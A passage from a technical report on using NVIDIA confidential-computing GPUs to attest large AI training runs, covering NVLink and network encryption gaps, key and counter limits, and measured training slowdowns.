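Results such as a saved checkpoint take the same route in reverse. Commands to the GPU and kernels (the small programs it runs) also travel this route from the CVM, as Chrapek and colleagues point out. An operator who controls the host therefore cannot replace the training text or the code after they leave the CVM. The operator can still block the transfers, but that stops the run rather than producing a false result.

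Each transfer requires an extra copy and encryption on the CPU. A newer standard, TDISP, lets the GPU access the CVM's memory directly instead of through a bounce buffer, if both the CPU and the GPU support it.

### NVLink in plain text

The bounce buffer does not protect NVLink traffic. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its Protected PCIe verifier explains that the links and switches are outside the trust boundary of an ordinary multi-GPU confidential setup, so GPUs would have to encrypt everything they send over them. On Hopper, only the copy engines can do this. Sending all traffic through them would restrict how programs move data and add delay, so NVIDIA changed the security model "to trust NVLink data" and let the GPUs exchange it in plain text.

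Besides gradients, these links carry the partial results of tensor parallelism and, in a fully sharded run, the weights. None of this traffic has an authentication tag.

Suppose someone fits a device to one GPU's links that adds a tiny amount to selected partial sums. As in the ring example, every GPU ends up with the same wrong total, and the all-reduce between nodes spreads it to the other 255 servers. The 3,328 reports for that start remain genuine, because the firmware and software on every device are as approved. Ordinary error-detecting codes on the link catch electrical noise, but they would not expose this change either, because they use no secret key and the device can recompute them after altering the data.

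The switches are a smaller worry in this mode. They handle unencrypted data, so a switch with malicious firmware could alter it, but the CVM controls each switch and each switch produces its own report. A verifier can therefore rule out unapproved switch firmware, but the wiring between the chips produces no report.

In another thread on Nvidia's forum, *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a user asks whether a physical attack could compromise the NVLink data. The reply confirms that it could but lists three obstacles. NVLink is proprietary, so a device that can decode its signals may be hard to obtain. The attacker would probably have to modify the circuit board to insert one. The modification might also slow the link or corrupt data, which the user might notice.

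These obstacles are more reassuring for a cloud customer than for a verifier. The customer has an interest in noticing corrupted data, whereas a dishonest trainer who owns the server would have inserted the device, and could practise on spare boards for months. The reply deals mainly with listening to the link, though. Changing chosen numbers at full speed without causing errors is much harder than recording them, so a trainer would probably look for an easier way to cheat first.

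With Protected PCIe, then, the security of the message link inside each server depends on physical custody. The verifier has to know who could open the machines before and during the run. The trainer's word is not enough, so the evidence would have to come from something like tamper-evident seals or outside inspections. Such measures are familiar from other kinds of inspection, but relying on them gives up one advantage of attestation, which is that a verifier could check a run without having been there.

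### Encrypted NVLink on Blackwell

Blackwell removes much of this dependence. Its NVLink hardware encrypts and decrypts at nearly the full speed of the link, according to the forum reply on *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*. The traffic no longer has to pass through the copy engines.

Encryption alone would not be enough for a witness. AES-GCM encrypts data by XORing it with a stream of pseudorandom bits, so flipping one bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the decrypted data. In the usual number formats, one bit of each gradient gives its sign. An attacker who could find that bit in the ciphertext could turn a positive gradient into a negative one without knowing its size. The receiver detects the change by checking the authentication tag.

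Nvidia probably authenticates Blackwell's NVLink traffic, since encryption without authentication would be an odd choice for this purpose, but the white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur doesn't confirm it. They describe the links as encrypted without naming a cipher or mentioning an authentication tag. Elsewhere they write that the GPU uses AES-GCM on "all its ingress and egress paths", which would include NVLink and imply a tag. That sentence can't be literally true of every path, however, because the paper also covers Hopper, whose NVLink traffic they say is unencrypted in Protected PCIe mode. A verifier who has to rely on the links being authenticated would need a plain statement from Nvidia.

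Whether the links between GPUs authenticate their traffic matters more on Blackwell, where the host has a larger role. In Protected PCIe mode the NVLink switches belong to the CVM, but Nertney's instructions for multi-GPU Blackwell install Fabric Manager, the software that configures the switches, on the host. He notes that it can also run in a separate maintenance virtual machine or in the guest. When it runs on the host, the operator's software controls the routes between the GPUs. If the links authenticate their traffic, a host that misdirects or alters it can only make the run fail. Otherwise, the host may be able to influence the traffic without opening the server.

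Switch reports might help, but NVIDIA's July 2026 description of the evidence lists only the GPU's hardware report and the CPU's measurements. If a Blackwell node produces eight GPU reports and one CPU report, it has nine in total, compared with 13 for the Hopper node. Fewer reports do not necessarily make the evidence weaker, because a verifier does not need to trust a switch that can neither read nor alter the data it carries.

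### Keys and counters in a long run

A training run may keep the same CVMs busy for weeks, much longer than a typical GPU rental. The release notes for driver 580 list two limits that matter mainly for such long sessions.

Key rotation is the regular replacement of session keys. It matters because the more data a system encrypts under one key, the more material an attacker can collect. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that Nvidia's software replaces keys automatically, but in August 2025 Nvidia did not support rotation in Protected PCIe mode or on single Blackwell GPUs. In Protected PCIe mode, the only way to get new keys is to shut down the CVM and start it again. Nvidia warns that a sophisticated attacker with control of the host or physical access could record the encrypted traffic and try to break it or the key. It advises users to consult research on how much data one key can safely encrypt.

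The other limit is the supply of initialisation vectors, the 96-bit message numbers that AES-GCM uses. The cipher must never use the same number twice with the same key, because a repeat can expose data and let an attacker forge authentication tags. Each of the GPU's virtual copy engines has its own supply. When the numbers run out, transfers fail, and in Protected PCIe mode the application crashes.

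Nvidia lists counter exhaustion as a known issue, which suggests that only some of the 96 bits count messages and the rest are fixed. A counter that used all 96 would last about 2.5 trillion years at a billion messages a second. If only 32 bits counted, for example, a copy engine that handled 1,000 messages a second would run out in about 50 days, and one that handled 10,000 would run out in about five. The release notes do not give the actual number of counting bits, so a trainer would have to find the limit by testing or ask Nvidia.

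When the numbers run out, Nvidia's remedy is again to rotate the keys if the mode allows it and otherwise to restart the CVM. Running out is a safe failure for a witness because the hardware stops instead of repeating a number. But each planned restart creates another join for the verifier to check. In the 256-node example, it adds 3,328 reports and a new manifest. Restarting once a week during a month of training would add about 13,000 reports.

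The driver normally shuts down when no program is using the GPU, which can also cause an accidental restart. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Operations Guide* (2025) warns that in CC mode this shutdown destroys the session keys. The GPU will not open another session until a reset has erased its contents. Operators can prevent the shutdown by enabling persistence mode. The forced reset is useful to a verifier, though, because weights from an earlier session cannot stay in GPU memory for the next one. They have to come in again through the CVM, where the measured software can hash them.

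These restrictions come from the driver 580 documentation. Nvidia's July 2026 article on Blackwell does not mention key rotation, so it gives a trainer planning a long run no reason to assume that newer drivers have added it.

### Functions that training software loses

Nvidia advertises confidential computing as requiring no code changes, though on its product page it claims this only for "many supported workloads". Large training jobs are among the most likely to need changes, because their developers tune them closely to the hardware.

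Profiling is one example. Engineers use the GPU's performance counters to find out why a step is slow, but the counters could also leak information about the data, so Nvidia disables them in full CC mode. Its profiling tools, such as Nsight, do not work there. A trainer can tune in devtools mode and switch back for the real run, but cannot use the same tools if a problem appears during that run, because switching a node to devtools mode would make it fail attestation.

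The usual timing function is also inaccurate in CC mode. This affects autotuners, which time several versions of a computation and keep the fastest. NVIDIA's July article describes how developers of the inference library FlashInfer worked around the problem by reading a different clock on the GPU. Training software that tunes itself may need a similar change.

In Protected PCIe mode, NVIDIA supports only its own communication library, NCCL, for collective operations between GPUs, so a trainer that uses a custom library has to switch to NCCL. The mode also does not support CUDA's interprocess communication, which lets separate programs share GPU memory, or its multicast functions, which send the same data to several GPUs at once. It works only on air-cooled servers with exactly eight GPUs and four switches.

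Programs can normally ask the driver to lock existing CPU memory in place so that the GPU can read it directly. CC mode rejects these requests on both generations because the GPU must not read the CVM's private pages. Nvidia also doesn't support GPUDirect RDMA in CC mode, which normally lets a network card read GPU memory without involving the CPU, so gradients bound for another server have to pass through the bounce buffer.

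## What is protected between servers

Nvidia's confidential computing does not protect the network between servers. In the example run on 256 nodes, each node has its own protected environment, and gradients travel between nodes through network cards, cables and switches that the trainer may own.

### Why the protected environment ends at the node

A CVM runs on one computer, and its keys exist only in that computer's CPU and GPUs and in the driver inside the CVM. Another server therefore needs a CVM of its own. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its confidential container software, a CVM with several GPUs has to take all the GPUs on its host. (Version 1.1.0 of that software also adds support for the B300.)

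The network card, like any other device attached to the server, cannot reach the CVM's private memory or the GPUs' protected memory. A program normally gives another device access to a buffer by passing it a memory handle, a reference to that buffer. In CC mode, NVIDIA does not allow memory handles to leave the trusted boundary.

### How a gradient travels

Remote direct memory access (RDMA) lets a network card read and write a computer's memory without going through the CPU. GPUDirect RDMA extends this to GPU memory. Suppose that GPU A in one node has a partial sum that GPU B in another node needs. Without CC mode, the transfer works like this:

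1. A finishes the partial sum and leaves it in its own memory.
2. The communication library, which runs on the CPU, tells the network card where the numbers are.
3. The card reads them from A's memory across the PCIe bus and sends them over the network.
4. The card in the other node writes them into B's memory.
5. B adds its own numbers.

The CPUs set up the transfer but never handle the numbers. Usually nobody encrypts or authenticates them either.

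CC mode blocks this route at the third step. NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes list GPUDirect RDMA as "incompatible with CC", separately from features that a later release might enable. Asad and Grunseid describe it as still blocked in June 2026. The design itself creates one obstacle, because the network card would read unencrypted gradients out of the GPU. Encrypting them with the GPU's existing session keys would not help, because only that GPU and its own CVM hold the keys, so GPU B could not decrypt the gradients.

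The numbers therefore take a longer route, from GPU to CPU, across the network to the other CPU, and from there to the other GPU.

| Hop | Who encrypts and adds the tag | Who checks the tag and decrypts |
|---|---|---|
| GPU A to its CVM | A's copy engine | Nvidia's driver in the first CVM |
| First CVM to second CVM | The trainer's software, if it does so at all | The trainer's software in the second CVM |
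| Second CVM to GPU B | Nvidia's driver in the second CVM | B's copy engine |

Each hop uses different keys. Between hops, the numbers are in plain text only inside the two GPUs and the two CVMs, all of which produce attestation reports. Each number also passes through several buffers. Asad and Grunseid traced the transfers and found that Nvidia's driver manages its own bounce buffers for GPU traffic, while the Linux kernel uses a separate one for network traffic.

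The second hop is the most important one for a verifier. Nvidia's CC mode protects the first and third hops automatically, but whoever writes the training software has to add encryption between the CVMs. Without it, a run would still train normally and produce genuine reports on every device, but anyone who controlled a network switch could alter partial sums unnoticed. The verifier therefore has to read the training code and its configuration to check that each node encrypted what it sent and rejected messages without a valid tag.

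A ring all-reduce repeats the procedure many times. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the sender encrypts and the receiver decrypts in every round, and that even a GPU that only passes on a finished total has to decrypt it and encrypt it again. The number of rounds grows with the size of the ring, and a ring across 256 nodes takes 510 rounds.

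### Illustration: a 70-billion-parameter model

A model with 70 billion parameters has 140 GB of gradients in bf16, a number format that takes two bytes per value. The eight GPUs in each node first add up their gradients over NVLink, so that each has the node's total for one eighth of the parameters, or 17.5 GB. Each GPU then joins a ring with the GPUs that hold the same eighth in the other nodes. By the formula for the ring all-reduce, it sends almost twice 17.5 GB, or about 35 GB, at every weight update and receives the same amount.

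Many current servers have one 400-gigabit-per-second (50 GB/s) network card per GPU. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 GB/s for encrypted transfers between a B200 and its CVM, so in CC mode this link, rather than the network, is the bottleneck.

| Assumption | Speed | Time per update |
|---|---|---|
| GPUDirect RDMA at full network speed | 50 GB/s | 0.7 s |
| Encrypted host transfer, both directions at once | 10 GB/s each way | 3.5 s |
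| Encrypted host transfer, both directions sharing one CPU core | 10 GB/s in total | 7 s |
| Encrypted host transfer at the lower published speed | 3.5 GB/s | 10 s |

The third row may be the most realistic of the encrypted cases. Asad and Grunseid found that each GPU gets only about one CPU core's worth of encryption at a time, and that extra threads do not help. With 16 threads, transfers to the GPU fell to 5.4 GB/s. The fourth row uses another figure from the same paper, in which transfers to the GPU ran at 3.5 GB/s in CC mode and 51.6 GB/s without it.

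Whether these times slow down training depends on how long the GPUs spend computing, because software can send some gradients while it is still calculating others. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. With four million tokens per update on 2,048 GPUs, each GPU must do about 820 trillion operations. At 550 trillion per second, which Asad and Grunseid measured for a dense model in CC mode, that takes 1.5 seconds. Most of a 0.7-second exchange could happen during that time, but a 3.5-second exchange would more than double the step time. With ten million tokens per update, the computation would take 3.7 seconds, just long enough to cover the exchange in the second row of the table but not the one in the third.

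Small messages reduce throughput further. Asad and Grunseid measured only 4.9 GB/s for transfers of 256 KB and 1.9 GB/s for 64 KB, because each transfer takes a fixed time to set up. If the software starts an all-reduce whenever a node has 200 MB of gradients ready, each GPU's share is 25 MB, which a ring of 256 nodes splits into pieces of about 98 KB. Trainers could avoid such small pieces by collecting more gradients before each exchange, but they would then have less computation left to run during it.

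The detour also uses up the message numbers in the GPU's encryption. In Asad and Grunseid's trace, the driver decrypted data in pieces of about 517 KB. At that size, 35 GB takes about 68,000 pieces, or about 19,000 a second if the exchange takes 3.5 seconds. If each piece used one message number, a copy engine with a 32-bit counter (the hypothetical size used earlier) would run out of numbers after two and a half days of such traffic.

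### Remedies and their status

| Remedy | Announced | Documented | Shipping in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attested channels between CVMs | Needs no new product | Through standard protocols | Yes, but trainers have to build them into their software |
| Encryption by programs on the GPU | None found | None found | None found |
| Network cards that encrypt | Yes | Not in Nvidia's guides to CC mode | Cards yes, a direct path from a confidential GPU no |
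| TDISP for the GPU alone | Yes | As an option on Blackwell | Not among the modes in the August 2025 release |
| TDISP for GPU and network card | As a future direction | None found | Not on the B200 system tested in June 2026 |
| Confidential Grace Blackwell racks | None found | None found | Racks only |
| Confidential Vera Rubin racks | Yes, January 2026 | Not in the container release notes | Racks yes, confidential service announced |

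Trainers can already protect traffic between CVMs with an encrypted channel. Each end checks the other's attestation report, using the signed key exchange described for the cluster manifest. In a simple ring, a node needs channels to only two neighbours, whereas connecting every pair of 256 nodes would take 32,640 channels. The software can replace the session keys during the run without restarting anything.

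Attested channels close the gap in the message link, but they do not make the route faster, and they use CPU time. One core can encrypt about 13.9 GB/s, according to Asad and Grunseid, so a node whose eight GPUs each send and receive 10 GB/s would need about twelve cores for network encryption. A large server can spare that many, and this work can be spread over many cores, unlike the encryption between the driver and a GPU.

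### Encrypting on the GPU

A program on GPU A could encrypt the gradients once, for the whole route, with a key that GPU B also has. The two CVMs would agree on the key over their attested channel and pass it to their GPUs. The CPUs and network cards carrying the data could not read it, and any change they made to it would be detected.

Lee and colleagues see a problem with AES-GCM, the cipher that Nvidia uses. A GPU can encrypt the blocks in parallel because they are independent, but the cipher computes the authentication tag in sequence. This looks manageable, since a program could divide the gradients into thousands of pieces, each with its own tag, and process them in parallel.

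Getting the encrypted data out of the GPU is harder. In CC mode, data leaves the GPU for the host through the copy engines, which would encrypt it a second time and send it through the same slow channel. For a real gain in speed, Nvidia would have to let the network card read a part of GPU memory that holds only encrypted data. Nvidia's guides to CC mode don't describe such an option. The encryption would also take computing time away from training.

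### Network cards and TDISP

A network card can encrypt much faster than a CPU core. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reports that Nvidia's DOCA software supports end-to-end encryption at up to 800 gigabits per second, or 100 GB/s. SiliconANGLE (2026) attributes these functions to BlueField-4, a network processor that runs its own software. GPU traffic between racks goes through a different card, the ConnectX-9, which Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* rates at 1.6 terabits per second per GPU. The DOCA figure therefore does not show that Nvidia can encrypt gradients at that network's full speed.

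A card that encrypts gradients has to receive them in plain text, so a verifier has to trust the card. It needs a root of trust and signed measurements, and its report has to go into the manifest with the GPUs' reports. A Blackwell node with eight such cards would have 17 reports instead of nine. For a programmable card, the report would also have to cover the software the operator loads onto it. According to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* (2026), BlueField-4 gives operators a single point of control for setting up and isolating large systems. That control is useful to a cloud company, but a trainer who owns the machines would have it too.

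The link between the GPU and the card needs protection as well. TDISP (TEE Device Interface Security Protocol) is a standard for admitting a PCIe device into a CVM's protected environment. It works roughly as follows:

1. The CVM, with the help of trusted software on the CPU, checks the device's certificates and measurements.
2. The CPU and the device agree on keys to encrypt and authenticate the PCIe traffic between them, under a related standard called IDE (Integrity and Data Encryption).
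3. The device locks its configuration and reports the settings to the CVM.
4. If the CVM accepts them, the CPU allows the device to read and write the CVM's private memory directly. If someone later changes the locked settings, the device leaves the protected state.

Nertney and Mandakolathur note that any PCIe switch between the CPU and the GPU must also let the encrypted traffic through. Their white paper is inconsistent about whether TDISP is available yet. It presents TDISP as an alternative to bounce buffers for a Blackwell GPU with suitable firmware and drivers, but a later passage describes its use with the B100 and B200 as being in the future. Nvidia's release notes from the same month list only bounce-buffer modes.

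If the GPU used TDISP but the network card did not, gradients would reach the CVM without the driver's slow encryption, but they would still have to go through CPU memory to the network card. Asad and Grunseid write that GPUDirect RDMA could work inside the protected environment if both devices supported TDISP, but that the necessary hardware and driver support was not yet shipping on their B200 system.

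TDISP covers the path only as far as the card. The trainer would still need encryption on the network, with keys that the attested CVMs control. With both in place, the hardware would encrypt a gradient from GPU to card, from card to card and from card to GPU. None of the products and guides discussed here provides that complete path.

### Rack-scale protection

Nvidia also builds racks in which NVLink connects 72 GPUs. Grace Blackwell racks combine Blackwell GPUs with Nvidia's Grace CPUs, and the newer Vera Rubin NVL72 combines Rubin GPUs with 36 Vera CPUs. StorageReview calls the Vera Rubin rack the first to offer Nvidia's confidential computing across a whole rack, which implies that Grace Blackwell racks do not. Nvidia's documentation also suggests this, since Nertney and Mandakolathur list an Intel or AMD CPU as a requirement for confidential computing on Blackwell, and the container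 release notes list no Grace system.

The Vera CPU has its own confidential computing features, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*. StorageReview reports that the NVL72 rack encrypts data in transit on every bus, across CPUs, GPUs and NVLink. NVIDIA's product page *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises performance close to that of an unencrypted system.

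A larger protected environment would greatly reduce the traffic that has to leave it. Take 28 such racks, with 2,016 GPUs, and the same 70-billion-parameter model. After the GPUs in a rack add up their gradients over NVLink, each holds 1/72 of the result, or 1.9 GB, and sends about 3.8 GB to other racks. Even at 10 GB/s that takes 0.4 seconds, compared with 3.5 seconds for eight-GPU servers, and the GPUs could overlap it with 1.5 seconds of computation. The actual speed may differ, because the 10 GB/s figure comes from a server that connects its GPUs over PCIe, while the Vera CPU uses NVLink-C2C, which is faster.

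NVIDIA connects racks through InfiniBand or its Spectrum-X Ethernet, so the trainer still needs attested channels or trusted network cards to protect traffic between them. A verifier would also need to know how the 36 CPUs and 72 GPUs in a rack prove that they belong together, and whether the rack produces one attestation report or many.

Tom's Hardware reports that NVLink switches can do some of the arithmetic in collectives. A switch cannot add up gradients encrypted with AES-GCM without decrypting them first. If Nvidia keeps this function in confidential mode, the verifier will have to trust the switches and see attestation reports from them. If Nvidia turns it off, some collectives will run more slowly.

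Vera Rubin racks reached customers before there were any reports of a cloud company offering their confidential mode. Tech Edition reported in June 2026 that Vera Rubin had entered production. Patrizio's *CoreWeave brings Nvidia Vera Rubin, AI tools to its cloud services* (2026) reported on 1 October that the racks were available in CoreWeave's cloud. Google planned to follow in November with a service called A5X, according to ServerNews' *Google Cloud и NVIDIA запустят в ноябре инстансы на базе Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026). A machine-written Chinese news summary from October, DoNews' *谷歌云宣布扩展英伟达Rubin平台，最多部署96万个GPU*, adds that Google will be the first to offer Nvidia's rack-scale confidential computing, which would mean that CoreWeave's racks did not yet have it.

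Google's version will run on bare-metal instances, which have no cloud hypervisor. A trainer who rented one would control the host software, but the hardware would stay in Google's buildings. This could suit a verifier, because the trainer would find it hard to attach a device to the cables without Google's cooperation.

### Confidential clusters in the cloud

Tech Edition names eleven cloud providers that are adopting Nvidia's confidential computing, including Microsoft Azure, IBM Cloud, CoreWeave, Lambda and Nebius. A provider can adopt the technology by renting out single GPUs, so these providers may not offer confidential clusters. Google's July 2026 update included a preview of CVMs with the RTX PRO 6000, according to DoNews' *谷歌升级机密计算服务，支持Blackwell GPU与提示词加密* (2026). Nvidia's August 2025 release supported only one such GPU per CVM. Google's update also added Hopper GPUs to Confidential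 Space, which organisations can use to train models jointly without showing each other their data.

Google has also announced a confidential system built on its own AI chips, the TPU 8tx. Google's monthly product summary, *What's new in AI infrastructure and orchestration in November* (2026), presents it as a system for inference (running finished models) and fine-tuning. EconoTimes' *Google Taps Fifth-Generation AMD EPYC CPUs for Its Confidential TPU 8tx System* (2026) reports that it also supports smaller-scale training. Neither describes it as a system for training large models from scratch.

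A brief search in early December 2026 found no cloud provider that documents a multi-node confidential GPU cluster with protected traffic between nodes. A customer could still rent several confidential servers and connect them with attested channels, at the speeds worked out above. The search also found no published training run that used confidential GPUs in more than one node. Asad and Grunseid trained models on eight GPUs in a single server and did not measure transfers between servers, and Lee and colleagues used at most four GPUs in their experiments.

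## What the protection costs in training speed

Published measurements of the slowdown from CC mode when training on several GPUs range from 11% to a factor of more than 80. The highest figures come from an emulation, and the lowest from Nvidia's own encryption on recent chips. None of the measurements includes traffic between servers.

### Emulated encryption between GPUs

Lee and colleagues studied data-parallel training before Nvidia released drivers that could encrypt traffic between GPUs. They wrote their own GPU programs to encrypt and authenticate the gradients with AES-GCM, and split each message into numbered chunks so the GPU could compute the authentication tags in parallel.

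They checked these programs against real CC mode on a single H100. Emulated training times differed from the real ones by 1.3% on average for the language models BERT and GPT-2, and by 13% and 16% for two ResNet image classifiers. But a single GPU doesn't exchange gradients with other GPUs, so the check provides little evidence about the part of the emulation that caused most of the slowdown.

On four GPUs, one training iteration took 8.68 times as long on average across six models as it did without the protection. ResNet-50 slowed the least, taking 3.29 times as long, while GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, took 41.6 times as long. The average is presumably a geometric mean, since both GPT-2 models took more than 40 times as long and an ordinary average would therefore be at least 16. On eight GPUs, the average rose to 16 times and GPT-2 XL reached 81.8 times.

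Lee and colleagues explain these results by counting cryptographic operations. A ring all-reduce among *n* GPUs takes *n* − 1 rounds to add up the gradients and another *n* − 1 to pass the totals around. In each round, every GPU encrypts one outgoing piece and decrypts one incoming piece, so each GPU performs 4(*n* − 1) operations per all-reduce.

One iteration contains many all-reduces. PyTorch, the software they used, collects gradients in a "bucket" and starts an all-reduce whenever the bucket is full, so that the exchange can run while the GPU computes the remaining gradients. With *k* all-reduces per iteration, the count for each GPU is:

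4*k*(*n* − 1)

GPT-2 XL needs 142 all-reduces, so with four GPUs, each performs 4 × 142 × 3 = 1,704 operations per iteration. ResNet-50 needs five all-reduces, so each GPU performs 60 operations.

The encryption overhead depends more on the number of operations than on the amount of data. Going from two GPUs to four triples the number of operations, and Lee and colleagues found that the overhead tripled too. The data that each GPU encrypts and decrypts grows by only half, because a larger ring cuts the gradients into smaller pieces. Most of the emulated overhead must therefore have been a fixed amount of time per operation, regardless of its size.

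This suggests sending fewer, larger messages. Lee and colleagues tried this with GPT-2 XL by raising PyTorch's bucket size limit. The last column below multiplies the number of exchanges by the time each one takes.

| Bucket limit | Size of each exchange | Exchanges per iteration | Relative cost of one | Relative total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 44 MB | 145 | 1.00 | 145 |
| 100 MB | 123 MB | 49 | 1.08 | 53 |
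| 200 MB | 246 MB | 26 | 1.24 | 32 |
| 400 MB | 430 MB | 9 | 1.60 | 14 |
| 800 MB | 861 MB | 8 | 2.69 | 22 |

With the 400 MB limit, an iteration took 1.62 times as long as without encryption on two GPUs and about 3 times as long on four. The published numbers are not fully consistent. Nine exchanges of 430 MB total only 3.9 GB, while the other rows total 6 to 7 GB. Lee and colleagues also report that the larger buckets made the four-GPU run 7.31 times faster, which would reduce the slowdown from 41.6 times to 5.7 times, not 3. Larger buckets clearly help, but by how much is uncertain.

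Fully sharded training, which splits the weights across the GPUs, slowed down much less, even without this tuning. On two GPUs, GPT-2 XL took only 21% longer with encryption. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the smaller amount of data in each exchange. Another possible explanation is that each GPU performed only 10 cryptographic operations per iteration instead of 568, because the sharded version used five collectives, each equivalent to half an all-reduce.

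### Real hardware with CC mode on and off

Asad and Grunseid were able to use Nvidia's own multi-GPU mode. They trained models on one server with eight B200s, first with confidential computing on and then with it off, using the same host and disk image.

| Model | Parallelism | Step, CC off | Step, CC on | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 41 billion parameters, bf16 | Tensor | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
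| The same model, FP8 | Tensor | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| Mixture of experts, about 43 billion | Expert | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, while a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its sub-networks. The FP8 number format stores each value in one byte, and bf16 stores it in two. Engineers normally choose FP8 for speed, but in this test it was 4% slower than bf16 with CC mode off and 14% slower with CC mode on. Asad and Grunseid therefore recommend bf16 for confidential training on eight GPUs.

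Asad, Grunseid and their co-author Daniyal Khan work for Confidential, a company that runs AI inference, training and agents in TEEs and benefits if customers believe the overhead is small. But their comparison is simple enough for anyone with the same server to repeat. They report one step time for each setting, and single passes of their inference tests varied by about two percentage points, so the difference between 11% and 13% may be noise.

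A second company that sells confidential AI services found larger losses. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, describe tests by their company, Tinfoil, in which they fine-tuned existing models on eight GPUs. Throughput, the amount of text processed per second, fell as follows:

| Model and GPUs | All weights trained | LoRA |
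|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B on eight H200s | 18.0% | 32.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B on eight B300s | 21.0% | 29.7% |

A 21% fall in throughput makes a run 27% longer. LoRA trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Verma and Drean explain that a LoRA step contains less arithmetic but almost as much coordination, so coordination takes up a larger share of the time. They ran each test once per mode and took the median speed, typically over 80 to 100 steps.

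Full fine-tuning resembles training from scratch more than LoRA does, because it updates every weight. But short fine-tuning recipes may keep the GPUs less busy than a carefully tuned large run, which could explain why these speed losses exceed those reported by Asad and Grunseid.

### Where the time goes

CC mode barely slows the arithmetic. Once the weights and text are in GPU memory, the GPU multiplies matrices at its usual speed, because it does not have to decrypt anything. The extra time comes from sending commands to the GPU and exchanging data between GPUs. Asad and Grunseid found that their GPUs drew less power in CC mode, since they spent more time waiting.

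The CPU starts each kernel with a command, and one training step can involve thousands of these commands. CC mode sends them through the encrypted channel. On a B300, Verma and Drean measured 26 microseconds per command with CC mode on, compared with 7.4 with it off. On Hopper, the time roughly doubled.

Asad and Grunseid tested whether the extra time per command could explain a real slowdown. On one B200, a language model with 9 billion parameters took 4.51 milliseconds per step of text generation without CC mode and 6.79 with it. They had measured an extra 12 microseconds per command, and the software sent about 185 commands per step. That adds about 2.2 milliseconds per step, which is almost the entire difference.

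Engineers can avoid much of this delay. A CUDA graph records a fixed sequence of kernels, which the CPU can start with a single command. The CPU can also send commands ahead of time, so that the next command can arrive while a long kernel is still running. Training a large model involves many long kernels. In the bf16 test, CC mode added 1.85 seconds to each step. At 12 microseconds per command, about 154,000 commands would have to hold up the GPU in each step to account for all of that time.

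Confidential computing slows exchanges between GPUs for several reasons. One is that encryption slows large transfers. Verma and Drean found that Blackwell's NVLink kept 89% of its bandwidth with confidential computing on, and in Asad and Grunseid's test with four B200s, all-reduce speed fell from 185 to 156 GB/s.

The protection also adds a fixed delay of about 10 to 15 microseconds to each exchange, which hardly matters for a large message but can make up most of the time a small one takes. Asad and Grunseid found that a short write from one GPU to another typically took 14.5 microseconds, up from 3.7. Verma and Drean suspect that Nvidia's firmware causes the delay. They measured 9 to 13 microseconds on H200s, whose NVLink traffic is unencrypted, so link encryption does not seem to be the cause.

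CC mode also prevents Blackwell's NVLink switches from adding up gradients in transit, because the switches receive only encrypted data. The GPUs have to send more data and add the gradients themselves.

Encrypted collectives may not explain the whole training slowdown, although Asad and Grunseid attribute all of it to them and describe it as a limit that software can't remove. In their figures, all-reduce bandwidth falls from 185 GB/s to 156, which would make a step 19% longer if it consisted only of all-reduces, yet the FP8 run took 24% longer. Fixed costs probably explain some of the difference, especially as FP8 training needs extra small operations to keep values within the format's narrow range. The H200 results also suggest that fixed costs matter, since full fine-tuning there lost 18% of its throughput without any encryption on NVLink.

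If much of the slowdown comes from a fixed overhead on each command and message, software could reduce it by combining them. Nvidia's engineers and others have done this for inference. Asad and Grunseid found that unmodified software lost 34 to 39% of its throughput on a single B200, and that modified software lost about 1% in most tests. They did not report a similar improvement for training.

### Why the emulation was so much slower

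The emulation and the B200 test differ in at least four ways, so their results cannot show exactly how much each difference contributed.

The B200 encrypts NVLink traffic in dedicated circuits, whereas Lee and colleagues' emulation had to run its encryption programs on the GPU's general-purpose cores. With two GPUs, cryptography in the emulation took more than 93% of the iteration time for both GPT-2 models. The emulation is therefore a poor guide to Blackwell's NVLink. It is more relevant to encrypting gradients in GPU programs before sending them to another server, which would also use the general-purpose cores.

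Message size is the only difference that Lee and colleagues tested separately. Larger buckets alone reduced the slowdown for GPT-2 XL on four GPUs from 41.6 times to about 3 times, or to 5.7 times by their other figure. A slowdown measured with PyTorch's default bucket size therefore reflects that setting more than it reflects encryption.

Lee and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL with a batch size of one text sequence per GPU, because the model took up so much memory. GPT-2 reads at most 1,024 tokens at a time, so four GPUs processed no more than 4,096 tokens between exchanges. The dense model on the B200s processed roughly 280,000 tokens per step, judging by its reported speed and the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token.

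In data-parallel training, the size of the gradients depends on the model, not on how much text each GPU processes. Each GPU can process many sequences, add up their gradients locally and exchange only the total. If each GPU had processed 64 sequences before an exchange, the computation would have taken about 64 times as long, while the encryption would have taken no longer. The slowdown of about 200% that remained after tuning would then have shrunk to about 3%. This rough calculation suggests that batch size could explain as much of the gap as the hardware does.

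Lee and colleagues used data parallelism, which required the GPUs to exchange all their gradients. Asad and Grunseid used tensor parallelism for the 41-billion-parameter model, where GPUs exchange partial results instead. This traffic grows with the amount of text, so a larger batch would not reduce its share of the work.

For a trainer with Blackwell servers, the measurements with CC mode on and off are the better evidence of the slowdown inside a server, but they come from only two companies and cover few models. A slowdown of 11 to 27% is a reasonable range for training all of a large model's weights, with the lower end more likely for software tuned to the hardware.

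### Training on a single GPU

A single GPU has no gradients to exchange, so CC mode affects only its communication with the CPU. The slowdown depends on how much arithmetic the model does for each byte of input. On one H100, CC mode made training a ResNet model 10% slower, even though transfers between CPU and GPU took nearly 13 times as long. A two-tower network, a type of recommendation model that reads a lot of data and does little arithmetic on it, took 239% longer to train.

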